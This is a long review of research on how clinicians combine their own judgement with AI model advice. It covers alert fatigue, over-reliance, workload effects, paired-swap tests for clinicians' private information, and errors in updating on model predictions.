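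Interviews provide some of the missing evidence about hours and shifts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, who said their alert fatigue varied with their work. It was worse on ward rounds, on after-hours shifts, at the end of a shift and at the very start, when they did not yet know enough about the patients to respond. They minded the total number of alerts only when the alerts were repetitive, irrelevant or arrived several at a time.

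Some of the doctors found alerts useful even when they dismissed them within a second or two, because a glance was enough to remind them of something. A high override rate is therefore weak evidence that clinicians are ignoring an alert. The alerts in both studies came mostly or entirely from fixed rules. Newton and colleagues suggest that busy doctors could automatically accept AI alerts, which are more often right, instead of dismissing them.

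### Overruling the model because the service is full

*Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Workload*, the draft study of child-welfare screening, shows a different reason to depart from a model. In a county in the north-eastern United States, call screeners and their supervisors decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A model scores each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove a child from the home within two years. The researchers counted a decision as a departure if staff investigated a report that scored below 15 or did not investigate one that scored 15 or more, and 36% of decisions were departures.

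The model does not account for load, and staff departed from its advice more often when the agency had either few or many open cases. They investigated more low-risk families when few cases were open and left more high-risk families uninvestigated when many were. Each additional 100 open cases was associated with about 24% lower odds of an investigation.

Departures did not increase on days with many calls, although they should have if tired or rushed screeners were making mistakes. They varied with the number of families already receiving services, which affects the caseworkers who take over later, not the screeners. This suggests the screeners were using what they knew about capacity.

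The evidence that departures rose at high load is weaker than the evidence for the pattern at low load. Based on the published coefficients, the rate of departures was lowest at about 2,130 open cases, roughly the most the agency had at any time. Because the coefficients are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1,830 to 2,560, so departures may hardly have risen at high load. The researchers also chose the cut-off of 15 themselves. The agency has separate rules for the clearest high-risk and low-risk reports, so many of these "departures" did not contradict any recommendation the staff had seen.

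Even if the screeners were responding to capacity, their decisions may not have been good. Turning away borderline families makes sense if extra investigations would delay help for families in greater danger. But a 10% increase in open investigations was associated with investigations lasting only about 1% longer, and the association was borderline significant. The draft doesn't report whether children in families turned away at busy times came to more harm than those turned away at quiet times, a comparison that would settle the question.

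The same thing can happen in an emergency department. A doctor with one free CT slot may scan the patient whose X-ray scored 91 and observe the one who scored 55, although both scores are above the model's cut-off. Auditors would be wrong to count the second decision as under-reliance. They could still reasonably ask whether the department wants each doctor to set the cut-off alone, since two patients with the same score could then get different care depending on who is on duty.

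### Differences between people

Load is only one influence on reliance, and some people accept bad advice much more readily than others under the same conditions. Swaroop and colleagues split their volunteers into two halves by how much they over-relied on the AI. The volunteers' group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, with or without the timer. Only the less over-reliant half achieved complementarity. This is partly a result of the grouping, because rejecting bad advice improves accuracy. But much the same pattern appeared when the researchers formed the groups from the first half of the session and measured accuracy in the second.

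Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, found a quick way to identify people who over-rely on AI. They inserted easy puzzles with deliberately wrong advice into the session. After two of these, about six minutes in, they could tell with 92% accuracy whether a volunteer belonged to the more or the less over-reliant half. Response times and personality questionnaires did not improve the prediction.

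The over-reliant volunteers took about 26 seconds per puzzle when they saw the advice first, compared with 46 seconds for the others. They also reported less effort and less pressure. A hospital that asks its staff who feels rushed may therefore miss the people who check the model least. Testing staff on a few archived cases with known answers and wrong advice would be better, although Swaroop and colleagues expect over-reliance to vary with the task and perhaps with the day.

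They then adapted the display to each person. Over-reliant volunteers saw no recommendation when the AI was uncertain, and this improved their accuracy. However, the study treated the AI as uncertain exactly when its answer was wrong, so the software hid all the wrong advice and nothing else. Real models are sometimes confident and wrong, so a hospital should expect a smaller gain.

### Whether AI lightens the work

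An AI tool can also change the workload itself. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies covering 2,885 staff. Most used versions of the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure and effort.

Thirteen of the studies tested software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Staff who used it generally reported less effort and less burnout, but most were early volunteers, and few studies had a control group. Results for tools that give diagnostic advice were mixed. A decision aid for massive blood transfusion reduced the workload score from 64.5 to 57.1 in a simulation. A sepsis model that sent alerts in a children's emergency department raised the score from 43 to 57. With a detection tool for prostate MRI, reading time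 rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes and the workload score did not change significantly. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on imaging tools and alerts as very low.

None of the 21 studies used a validated measure of excessive trust in the AI, declining vigilance or the effort of checking the AI's output. A lower workload score could therefore mean either that the tool did some of the work or that staff had stopped checking it. To tell these apart, a hospital needs to measure how often staff accept wrong advice as well as how hard they find the work.

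### Design choices and their cost in seconds

In the puzzle experiment, asking users for their own answer first added 3 seconds per case without the timer and 14 seconds with it. It reduced over-reliance by 5 percentage points without the timer and 15 with it. Over 100 timed cases, this adds about 23 minutes and prevents about six acceptances of an inferior or wrong recommendation, which is nearly four minutes for each one prevented. Accuracy was only 2 percentage points higher, and the difference was not significant.

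When a department is quiet, it could reasonably ask for the clinician's answer first, because the extra time matters little and the hospital can measure the switching rates. When the department is full, the choice depends on the finding. If the model is much more accurate than an overloaded clinician, showing its answer first saves time and probably loses little accuracy. If the clinician is about as accurate as the model, or often has information that the model lacks, the extra 14 seconds for the clinician to answer first are easier to justify, especially where a wrong answer does serious harm. Each department needs to time its own cases, because reading a scan is different from solving a logic puzzle.

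A compromise is to have clinicians answer before seeing the advice only on difficult cases. When volunteers under time pressure saw a random mix of arrangements, answering first raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70% among the half who over-relied on the AI. Averaged over all volunteers and puzzles, answering first took 23 seconds longer than seeing the advice first. If one case in five is hard, using it only on those cases adds about 5 seconds per case on average. But the software has to recognise the hard cases. Mixing arrangements may also make people rely more on bad advice. Volunteers without a timer relied more on bad advice shown first when only some of their puzzles showed the advice first.

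The New York results suggest a limit of about three alerts per visit. Suppose a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, or 0.60 per visit. If each extra reminder cuts the acceptance rate by 30%, the clinician accepts 14% of four reminders (0.56 per visit) and about 10% of five (0.49), so the fourth reminder reduces the total number accepted. This assumes that the pattern seen across clinicians also holds across one clinician's own visits, which nobody has shown. The typical clinician in the study was already receiving 3.2 reminders per visit.

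Repeated reminders are the first alerts to remove. They made up about a quarter of the reminders, and clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode its repeats 88% of the time. Removing repeats would also lose the 12% that clinicians didn't override, so a hospital should keep them for the few omissions that are dangerous. A typical clinician in the study received about 4,200 reminders a year, so if dismissing one takes five seconds, removing all the repeats would save only about an hour and a half a year. The larger benefit would be that clinicians pay more attention to the remaining reminders.

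If staff are overruling the model because the service is full, the hospital can set a separate cut-off for busy periods and show how many scanner slots or beds are free, so that doctors don't have to adjust for capacity case by case. Doctors could also click a reason for overruling the model, such as "no capacity" or "examination findings". This would take a few seconds and would let the hospital separate decisions caused by load from those based on something the doctor knows about the patient.

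## Testing whether clinicians know something the model does not

A doctor who overrules the model because of "examination findings" may know something useful, or may be acting on an impression unrelated to the outcome. A hospital can use its own records to find out which is more common. Comparing the doctors' average accuracy with the model's won't show this, because doctors who are less accurate overall may still have information that the model lacks.

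*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) uses a simulation to show that an expert can be less accurate than a model and still have information the model lacks. The outcome is the sum of a recorded quantity, an unrecorded quantity and some noise. The model makes the best possible use of the recorded quantity. The simulated expert sees both quantities but notices only whether each is above or below zero, and is somewhat erratic. The expert's mean squared error is 2.67, twice the model's 1.33, and the best linear rescaling of the expert's predictions only reduces it to 1.92. Those predictions still carry information about the unrecorded quantity, which no model trained on the recorded one could supply.

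### Swapping decisions within pairs

To detect such information, Alur and colleagues compare patients who look the same to the model. If two patients have identical recorded data, every model that uses those data has to treat them identically. A doctor with no other information can only guess which of the two will do worse. In formal terms, the doctor's decision Ŷ and the outcome Y are then independent, given the recorded data X. The test looks for evidence against this:

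1. Pair patients whose recorded data are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the errors in the doctors' real decisions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two decisions, so that each patient gets the decision the doctor made for the other. Count the errors again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, for example 1,000.
5. Calculate the share of these shuffled datasets that have no more errors than the real one. This share is the p-value. If it is small, chance is a poor explanation for how well the decisions fit the patients, so the doctors probably used information outside X.

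Suppose a hospital has ten pairs of patients with bleeding from the gut. A doctor admitted some of them and sent the others home, and some later needed urgent treatment.

| What happened within the pair | Pairs | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor admitted the patient who needed treatment and sent the other home | 5 | Two more errors |
| Doctor sent home the patient who needed treatment and admitted the other | 1 | Two fewer errors |
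| Doctor made the same decision for both | 3 | None |
| Doctor made different decisions, but the outcomes were the same | 1 | None |

Only the first six pairs are informative, because a swap changes nothing in the other four. The coin tosses can arrange these six pairs in 2⁶ = 64 ways, all equally likely if the doctor has no extra information. One arrangement has all six pairs the right way round, and six arrangements have five. Seven of the 64 arrangements have at least as many pairs right as the doctor's five, so the p-value is 7/64, or 0.11. Alur and colleagues break ties at random, so on average they would count only three of the six arrangements that tie with the doctor and get 4/64, or 0.06. If the doctor had got all six pairs right, the p-value with ties counted in full would be 1/64, or 0.016.

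### Emergency admissions for bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three US hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They compared the doctors with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk that runs from 0 to 23 and is based on nine items such as haemoglobin, blood pressure and fainting. They treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return within 30 days after being sent home. About 42% of the patients had one of these outcomes.

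The score looks at least as accurate as the doctors on average. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, with a sensitivity of 99%, a specificity of 24% and an accuracy of 55%. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have given a sensitivity of 98% and an accuracy of 60%. Raising the cut-off to 7 would have increased accuracy to 79% but reduced sensitivity to 73%, which is too low to be safe.

The paired test nevertheless found strong evidence that the doctors had additional information. Among the 100 closest pairs, five swaps would have added errors and one would have removed them, as in the worked example, and the p-value was 0.061. Among 1,000 pairs with identical data, 42 swaps would have added errors and two would have removed them (p < 0.001). Only these 44 pairs, from 2,000 patients, were informative, probably because the doctors admitted both patients in most pairs.

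Part of the extra information may be about blood thinners, which make bleeding worse. The score doesn't include them, and a patient who is new to the hospital may have no record of taking them. Doctors may also have an advantage because they can see the exact values of haemoglobin and three other measurements, which the score sorts into a few bands. When Alur and colleagues paired patients on the exact values, 36 swaps added errors and six removed them, so the bands are unlikely to explain everything. However, no two patients matched exactly in that version, which makes the result less secure.

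### What can mislead the test

Poor matches can make doctors appear to know more than they do. In another simulation, Alur and colleagues gave an expert no private information and described each of 500 patients by three recorded quantities. When they paired all 500, the test reported private information in every run, although it should have done so in only about one run in 20. This happened because the patients in a pair differed slightly on the recorded data, and the expert's predictions reflected these differences.

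No two X-rays are identical, so a hospital testing its radiologists can instead pair patients who received the same score from the model. This test is easier to run, but it can only show that doctors know something the score leaves out, which a better model might extract from the same image. For the bleeding patients, pairing on the score gave much the same result as pairing on the nine items, with 36 swaps adding errors and three removing them.

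The test also assumes that the doctor's decision doesn't affect the outcome, which is doubtful for hospital admission. If treatment on the ward prevents a serious bleed, the admission looks unnecessary and the test underestimates the doctor. The opposite error is possible when treatment itself counts as a bad outcome, because some admitted patients may get treatment they didn't need. Alur and colleagues argue that this risk was limited, because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on treatment, and because their data showed when discharged patients came back. But the data included only returns to the same hospital system, so some of the 42-to-2 margin may come from how they recorded outcomes. The test is safer for diagnosis, since a doctor's reading of an X-ray can't change whether the lung had collapsed when the image was taken.

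A high p-value doesn't show that doctors have no extra information. Alur and colleagues ran simulations in which the recorded data were useless for predicting outcomes and the two patients in each pair always had different outcomes. With 1,200 patients, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an expert who ranked about 60% of pairs correctly. With 200 patients, the expert had to rank about 75% correctly for the test to have the same chance.

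### Groups that no model can tell apart

Exact matching can show that doctors add information on average, but it is a poor way to find out for which patients. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted 2,893 of the bleeding patients into 669 groups, with identical recorded data within each group, but most groups had only a handful of patients. They therefore used larger groups whose members' recorded data may differ, but not in any way that helps the available models predict the outcome.

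Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, give the formal definition. Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. A group of patients S is α-indistinguishable if, for every model f in F:

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. If α is close to zero, no model in the class can usefully predict which members of the group will have the outcome, although the group as a whole may be at high or low risk. An existing algorithm can divide all patients into groups that approximately meet this condition. The hospital then checks whether the doctor's judgement still predicts the outcome in each group. In groups where it does, the hospital bases its prediction on that judgement. In the others, it uses the group's average risk.

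Alur and colleagues prove that, within each group, the best linear prediction from the doctor's judgement has a lower mean squared error than any model in F, by at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α. Suppose half the patients in a group have a disease, and the doctor is right about 75% of those who have it and 75% of those who don't. The models can do no better than predict a 50% risk for everyone, which gives an error of 0.25. Predicting 75% for patients the doctor calls positive and 25% for the rest gives an error of 0.1875, which is lower by 0.0625. The covariance is 0.125, so 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² is also 0.0625.

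For the bleeding patients, F was the class of decision trees with up to three successive splits, and the 669 groups became seven. Among 724 patients held back for testing, the doctors' decisions still correlated with outcomes within these groups. However, using the decisions reduced the overall mean squared error only slightly, from 0.144 to 0.136, and the reduction was not significant.

The groups can also show where a doctor's judgement is most useful. Alur and colleagues examined one policy in which doctors decide only in the group where their judgement adds most, and a fixed rule admits or discharges everyone in the other six. Coverage would be 86%. Sensitivity would be 97.4% and the false-alarm rate 53.6%, compared with about 99.7% and 77.0% for the doctors. In a group of 724 patients, the policy would lead to roughly 100 fewer unnecessary admissions and seven more missed patients. Guidelines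 call for a sensitivity of at least 99%, so a hospital could not adopt this policy as it stands.

The most striking results come from chest X-rays. Alur, Raghavan and Shah compared three radiologists with eight leading models from a public competition on 500 X-rays, some of which showed atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). Overall, the radiologists and models performed about equally. In one group of 148 X-rays (29.6%), all eight models called every X-ray positive, and Alur and colleagues report that the radiologists outperformed every model. This result needs careful reading because they measured performance with a correlation coefficient, which is zero for any reader who always gives the same answer, so every model scored zero in this group.

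The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 films showed atelectasis. The models were therefore right on 106 films, and the three radiologists on 107, 97 and 107. The radiologists correctly cleared between 8 and 20 of the 42 negative films but missed between 7 and 29 of the positive ones. Their answers contained information that the models' answers lacked, but following the radiologists outright would hardly have improved accuracy.

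These radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they had no other information about the patient. They added a different reading of the same image, which a better model might also provide. The reference standard was the majority vote of five other radiologists, who may share some of the same habits. Alur and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound, since a radiologist at work would often know more about the patient.

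### What a signal is worth to the best possible user

Neither method puts a value on the doctor's information for a particular decision. Guo and colleagues, who found that radiologists' reports and image models add information to each other, calculate how much an ideal user could gain from it. This user knows how often each combination of signals goes with each outcome, and always makes the decision with the best expected payoff. If R is that user's average payoff, D the information already available and V a new signal, then:

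value of V = R(D and V) − R(D)

When the aim is to measure what doctors add, D is the model's output and V is the doctor's judgement. Swapping them measures what the model adds. Guo and colleagues assume that any information people use will show up in their decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) makes a similar assumption, treating people's unaided decisions as a stand-in for their private information. Yes-or-no decisions are a rough stand-in, because a doctor who is 51% sure gives the same answer as one who is 99% sure. Asking doctors for a probability before they see the model's output would preserve more of what they know.

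The value of a signal depends on how much each kind of error counts. All eight models called the same 148 X-rays positive. An ideal user who knew only this would call them all positive and be right on 106. The first radiologist called 113 of them positive, of which 89 (79%) showed atelectasis, and 35 clear, of which 17 (49%) showed it. The ideal user would follow this radiologist and be right on 107, a gain of one film. If a miss counted even 10% more than a false alarm, the ideal user would call every film positive whatever the radiologist answered. The radiologist's answer would then add nothing, although it changes the probability of disease by 30 points. A hospital should therefore decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm before it calculates what its doctors add.

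Guo and colleagues tested whether their measure predicts which model helps people more. They asked 421 online participants to estimate the prices of 12 houses each, first alone and then with a model's estimate. The participants saw six facts about each house, but the researchers disguised two, the year of remodelling and a quality rating, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One model used all six facts, and the other used only the four that participants could interpret. Adding noise to the first model's data made the two models about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. By the researchers' measure, the first model's estimates were worth about 75% more to the participants.

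The actual difference was much smaller. The first model reduced participants' error by 6.2 percentage points and the second by 6.0. Among participants who also saw an explanation highlighting what the model added to human judgement, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. If the groups were about equal in size, these averages imply that the second model helped slightly more when participants saw an ordinary explanation or none, reducing error by about 6.3 points, compared with 5.9 for the first. The measure gives the most that a user could gain, not whether people combine the information well enough to gain it.

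### Models that read more leave less side information

What counts as side information depends on the model's inputs. If a hospital gives its bleeding model each patient's drug list, recorded blood thinners are no longer side information, and repeating a test that found 42 pairs against two may show a narrower margin. Each result therefore applies only to the inputs the model had at the time, and the hospital should repeat the test when it gives the model notes, recorded speech or earlier images.

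Language models make it easier to use what clinicians write down. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained one to read a radiology report alongside an image model's score and pick out findings, rewarding a finding only if it improved on the best decision possible from the score alone. In one task, it looked for signs of heart trouble, such as an enlarged heart shadow, with blood tests as the reference. There is little evidence that this helps doctors, since the medical evaluation with people consisted of interviews with two specialists.

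A model that reads a doctor's notes may become more accurate but give that doctor less new information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves a version of this for a user who combines information perfectly. Among equally accurate models, those whose information overlaps more with the user's help the user less.

Overlap also arises when a model's inputs include clinicians' actions. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, and a model can learn that such orders predict sepsis. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely studied warning system. Its AUROC was 0.62 for all predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the evaluation excluded predictions made after the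 first sign that staff were planning treatment. In a similar comparison, the AUROC range for an updated version fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, so the problem doesn't affect every model equally.

The amount of side information therefore depends on when the model gives its advice. Just before ordering the cultures, the doctor has a suspicion that isn't in the model's data. A few minutes later, the order is in the record and gives the model part of that information. A hospital should run the paired test on the data that were available when the model gave its advice, not on the finished record. Running the test on the same patients with and without the clinicians' notes would show directly how much side information remains, but no published study appears to have done this.

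### Repeating the test at each level of load

A rushed doctor may gather less of the information that the model lacks. If the model reads notes and orders, its inputs may also get worse, because busy doctors write less or write later. Its accuracy could then change with workload, unlike that of a model that reads only the image.

Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan (2023) provide indirect evidence in *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue*. They used notes from 129,228 emergency visits to train a model to recognise doctors who had worked at least five of the previous seven days. The model also flagged notes from overnight shifts and notes written after many patients had come through. When a note's predicted fatigue was one standard deviation higher, the doctor's tests for heart attack were nearly a fifth less likely to find one. Tired doctors may have had less information about these patients, made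 worse use of it, or tested people at lower risk. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it did not compare patients with the same recorded data.

Nobody appears to have published the paired test separately for quiet and busy periods. The bleeding studies pool all hours, so their averages could hide a large difference between them. To compare the two, a hospital could classify each patient by the number of people waiting per doctor and pair patients only within the same level of load. Pairs that mix the two levels could mislead, because busy periods may bring sicker patients and different admission habits.

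The hospital should then compare the ratio of right-way to wrong-way pairs, which was 42 to two in the bleeding study. This ratio estimates the odds ratio between the doctors' decisions and the outcomes among patients with the same data. If busy doctors only become more willing to admit patients, fewer pairs will be informative but the ratio should change little. A clear fall in the ratio would mean their decisions contain less information beyond what the model has. Admission decisions also depend on how many beds are free, so a recorded estimate of the patient's risk would be a better measure of what the doctor knows.

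Such a study needs many patients. Suppose doctors order 90% of informative pairs correctly in quiet periods and 75% in busy ones. By the usual formula for two proportions, the hospital needs about 100 informative pairs at each workload level for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If informative pairs are as common as in the bleeding study, that means about 4,500 patients at each level, more than the whole study included. A study of a decision on which doctors' answers were more evenly split would need far fewer patients, because doctors would give the same answer for both patients in fewer pairs.

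## Combining the clinician's information with the model's advice

A paired test can show that doctors know something the model does not, but not that they will decide better once they see the model's advice. To decide better, a doctor has to judge how much the advice adds to what they already know. Some of it may add nothing, because the doctor and the model have often looked at the same image.

### 227 radiologists in four conditions

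*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 227 professional radiologists combine their own information with a model's advice. The radiologists read chest X-rays from Stanford's hospitals in four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the clinical history, with a model's predictions, and with both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The model gave a probability for each finding, and the radiologists knew that it used only the image. The 140-radiologist analysis of who benefits from AI used part of the same data.

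The experiment had three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 in each condition. In the second, 33 radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the model and then with it. The second and third designs show how the same radiologist's judgement of the same patient changes with advice.

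The reference standard was again the average probability given by five experienced chest radiologists, and a finding counted as present if that average was above 50%. The main analysis covers two broad findings: a cloudy area in the lung (airspace opacity) and an abnormal outline of the heart or central chest.

The clinical history reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the reference by 4.0%, or about 0.9 points on a gap of roughly 22. This figure may slightly overstate the value of the history, because the five experts had read it too. The model's predictions made no significant difference to accuracy, with or without the history, but they made each reading about 4% longer, or roughly seven seconds per patient.

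Seeing the model's predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities 18.3% closer to the model's. The model was worth following, since its AUROC of 0.85 was better than that of 78% of the radiologists. But its predictions helped only in some cases, such as when the model was confident that a finding was absent, and did harm when its probability was in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent. Extra information can't harm someone who uses it perfectly, so the radiologists must have made mistakes in using the predictions.

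### Counting the same shadow twice

Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 patients given a chest X-ray have pneumonia. A certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 160 of those 200 and of 160 of the 800 without pneumonia, so half of the patients with the shadow have pneumonia. The shadow is four times as common in patients with pneumonia (80%) as in those without it (20%), so seeing it multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 4, from 1:4 to 1:1.

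The doctor also knows that this patient has no fever or cough. If this is four times as common among patients without pneumonia as among those with it, whether or not they have the shadow, the odds of pneumonia fall back to 1:4, a probability of 20%. The doctor then opens the model's result, which is positive.

If the model flags every film with this shadow and no others, the flag adds no information, and the correct probability is still 20%. A doctor who treats the flag as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again and arrives at 50%, so counting the shadow twice cancels out the side information.

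Treating the model's estimate as independent evidence can also push a doctor in the wrong direction. Suppose another doctor has seen only the shadow and puts the chance of pneumonia at 50%. The model has used the same shadow and other details of the film, and gives 30%. If the model is well calibrated, the right answer is 30%. But only 20% of all patients have pneumonia, so 30% on its own looks like evidence for the disease. A doctor who treats it as independent multiplies the odds by 1.7 and ends up at 63%, higher than either estimate.

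### Two errors in updating

Agarwal and colleagues describe how a radiologist's opinion changes with this formula:

log(odds after advice) = b × log(strength of the model's evidence) + d × log(odds before advice)

The strength of the evidence is the factor by which it should multiply the odds. A radiologist who uses the model perfectly has b = d = 1 and calculates the strength after allowing for what they already know. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist gives the model too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call *automation neglect*. If the radiologist calculates the strength as if the model's prediction were independent of their own reading, Agarwal and colleagues call the error *signal dependence neglect*. Economists call a common form of this error *correlation neglect*.

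Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) estimate b at 0.26 and d at 0.87 in an earlier version of the paper, which they revised in November 2025. The radiologists gave their own judgement nearly full weight and the model's about a quarter. In the pneumonia example, a flag that seems to multiply the odds by 4 would multiply them by only 1.4, so a doctor who started at 20% would end at about 26%. That estimate is too high if the flag came from the shadow the doctor had already seen, and far too low if it came from something equally informative that the doctor had missed, in which case the right answer would be 50%.

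Giving the model's advice too little weight can't explain the harm by itself. A radiologist with b below 1 and d equal to 1 moves in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision that changes improves. The formula that ignored dependence also fitted the data far better than the two versions that allowed for it, and it was the only one that reproduced the harm from uncertain predictions.

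The 2025 revision also sorts the readings by what dependence neglect would do to them:

| Expected effect of dependence neglect | Share of readings | Change in average error with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 24.7% | −11.1 points |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 53.8% | +3.3 points |
| Wrong direction | 21.5% | +4.3 points |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes cancel almost exactly, which fits the lack of any average benefit.

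The formula describes the radiologists' answers, but they may not have reasoned that way. A radiologist who simply moved part of the way towards the model's number would sometimes give the same answers. Agarwal and colleagues registered the experiment in advance, but not this part of the analysis.

They recommend that, unless training or another remedy corrects these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the model alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the model's prediction. The 2025 revision calculates how to divide cases for airspace opacity, at $10 per radiologist reading. If a missed case costs less than $100, the model should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should read up to half the cases, mostly without seeing the prediction. If radiologists combined the information perfectly, they should see the prediction in far more cases.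 The calculation treats one finding at a time, although a film may show several, and assumes that radiologists would read the same way if they knew why a case had come to them.

One of the paper's authors, Pranav Rajpurkar, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued for a similar separation of roles in an editorial in the journal *Radiology*, according to a press release from its publisher, RSNA (2025).

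### How much overlap is too much

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives a theory of when double counting outweighs the benefit of advice. The model's *marginal value* is the most that its output could reduce expected error for an ideal user who already has the doctor's information, much like the measure that Guo and colleagues use. The main result is:

gain from advice = marginal value of the model − penalty for misuse

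The penalty is the expected distance between the doctor's answer and a perfect user's answer. The equation holds for squared error, cross-entropy and related measures of error. Advice does harm when the penalty exceeds the marginal value.

The marginal value of a second source can be large even when neither source is much use alone. In one of the paper's examples, a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and the doctor and the model each detect 70% of cases with a 1% false-alarm rate. The chance of disease is only 6.5% after one positive answer, but 83.1% after two independent positive answers. If both answers are based on the same shadow in an image, the chance stays at 6.5%, but a doctor who assumes the answers are independent will still put it at 83.1%.

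To study cases between these extremes, the framework treats information as many small clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the model's clues that the doctor already has. The precision of a source, τ, is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. For a doctor who treats the model as independent, the expected squared error is:

error = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

Here τ₀ is the precision of what anyone would know before seeing the patient, τ_H is the precision of the doctor's information, and τ_A is the precision of the model's. The next table applies the formula with all three set to 1, so the doctor and the model would each have an error of 0.50 if working alone.

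| Overlap | Error if the doctor combines perfectly | Error if the doctor double counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 75% | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Most of the lost benefit comes from the overlap itself, which affects even a doctor who combines the two sources perfectly. But double counting turns a small gain into a loss. When the overlap λ is below 50%, advice helps a doctor who double counts, however weak the model is. Above 50%, it helps only if the model's precision exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1). With τ₀ and τ_H equal to 1, no model can produce complementarity once overlap reaches 75%.

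The same formula shows what can happen when a busy doctor gathers less side information. Suppose the doctor and the model share half their clues. In a quiet department, the doctor's error with advice is 0.44, better than the 0.50 for either alone. In a busy department, the doctor skips the bedside examination and loses all the clues that the model lacks. The doctor's error rises to 0.67 without advice and 0.56 with it, which is worse than the model's 0.50 alone.

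These thresholds depend on strong assumptions: the quantity being estimated and the errors are normally distributed, accuracy is measured by squared error, and the doctor knows exactly how reliable each source is and gives the model full weight. The radiologists gave it about a quarter of that weight, so they would double count less shared information than the doctor in the theory, but also miss more of the model's new information. The paper leaves measuring the overlap in real clinics to future work, so a hospital can use the theory to predict the direction of a change's effect but not to set a threshold.

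### Telling clinicians what the model was not given

One remedy is to remind clinicians which information the model lacks. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 664 people who predicted house prices. Participants saw eight facts about each house and the prediction of a model that had only five of them. The model lacked the number of bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the materials. One group got no reminder, one got a single notice at the start, and one also saw the missing facts highlighted for every house. Everyone practised on 12 houses with feedback, then predicted the prices of 12 more without feedback.

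With constant reminders, people's predictions more closely followed a combination of the model's estimate and the missing facts, mainly because experienced house-hunters stopped disregarding the model. But accuracy did not improve significantly. Participants' predictions were closer to the true price than the model's by about $17,500 without reminders, $15,600 with the initial notice and $20,200 with constant reminders. Among less experienced people, the initial notice alone increased errors.

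The task may have been too easy for reminders to matter. With only eight facts to consider and immediate feedback during practice, people in every group learned to use the bathrooms and the material rating. Reminders might help a doctor facing a long record more. However, the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment knew that the model used only the X-ray, and they still made both errors. A list of the model's missing inputs draws attention to evidence that only the doctor has, but double counting comes from evidence that the doctor and the model share. It might be more useful to tell doctors that the model's estimate already accounts for the shadow, but neither experiment tested such a message.

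Holstein and colleagues report no reading times. A short line beside the result would probably take a few seconds to read, and clinicians may stop noticing it after many cases.

### Taking the clinician's judgement first

If clinicians record an opinion before they see the advice, the advice can't influence how they read the image. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this order in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 findings. Eleven saw the model's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis.

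Clinicians agreed with the model slightly more often when its output appeared at once (91%) than when it came second (89%). For the findings on which experts disagree least, those who saw the output at once were slightly more accurate when the model was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). These differences largely cancelled out, and overall accuracy was 91% when the output appeared at once and 90% when it came second.

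The radiologists who answered before seeing the model's advice hardly used it. They changed 70 of 10,560 judgements, about 5% of those where they had disagreed with the model. The model alone was more accurate than the radiologists, at 94%, but only 7% of the findings were present, so a reader who marked nothing would have scored 93%. The model was more accurate because it raised fewer false alarms. It missed 18% of the findings that were present, compared with 16% and 17% for the two groups of radiologists.

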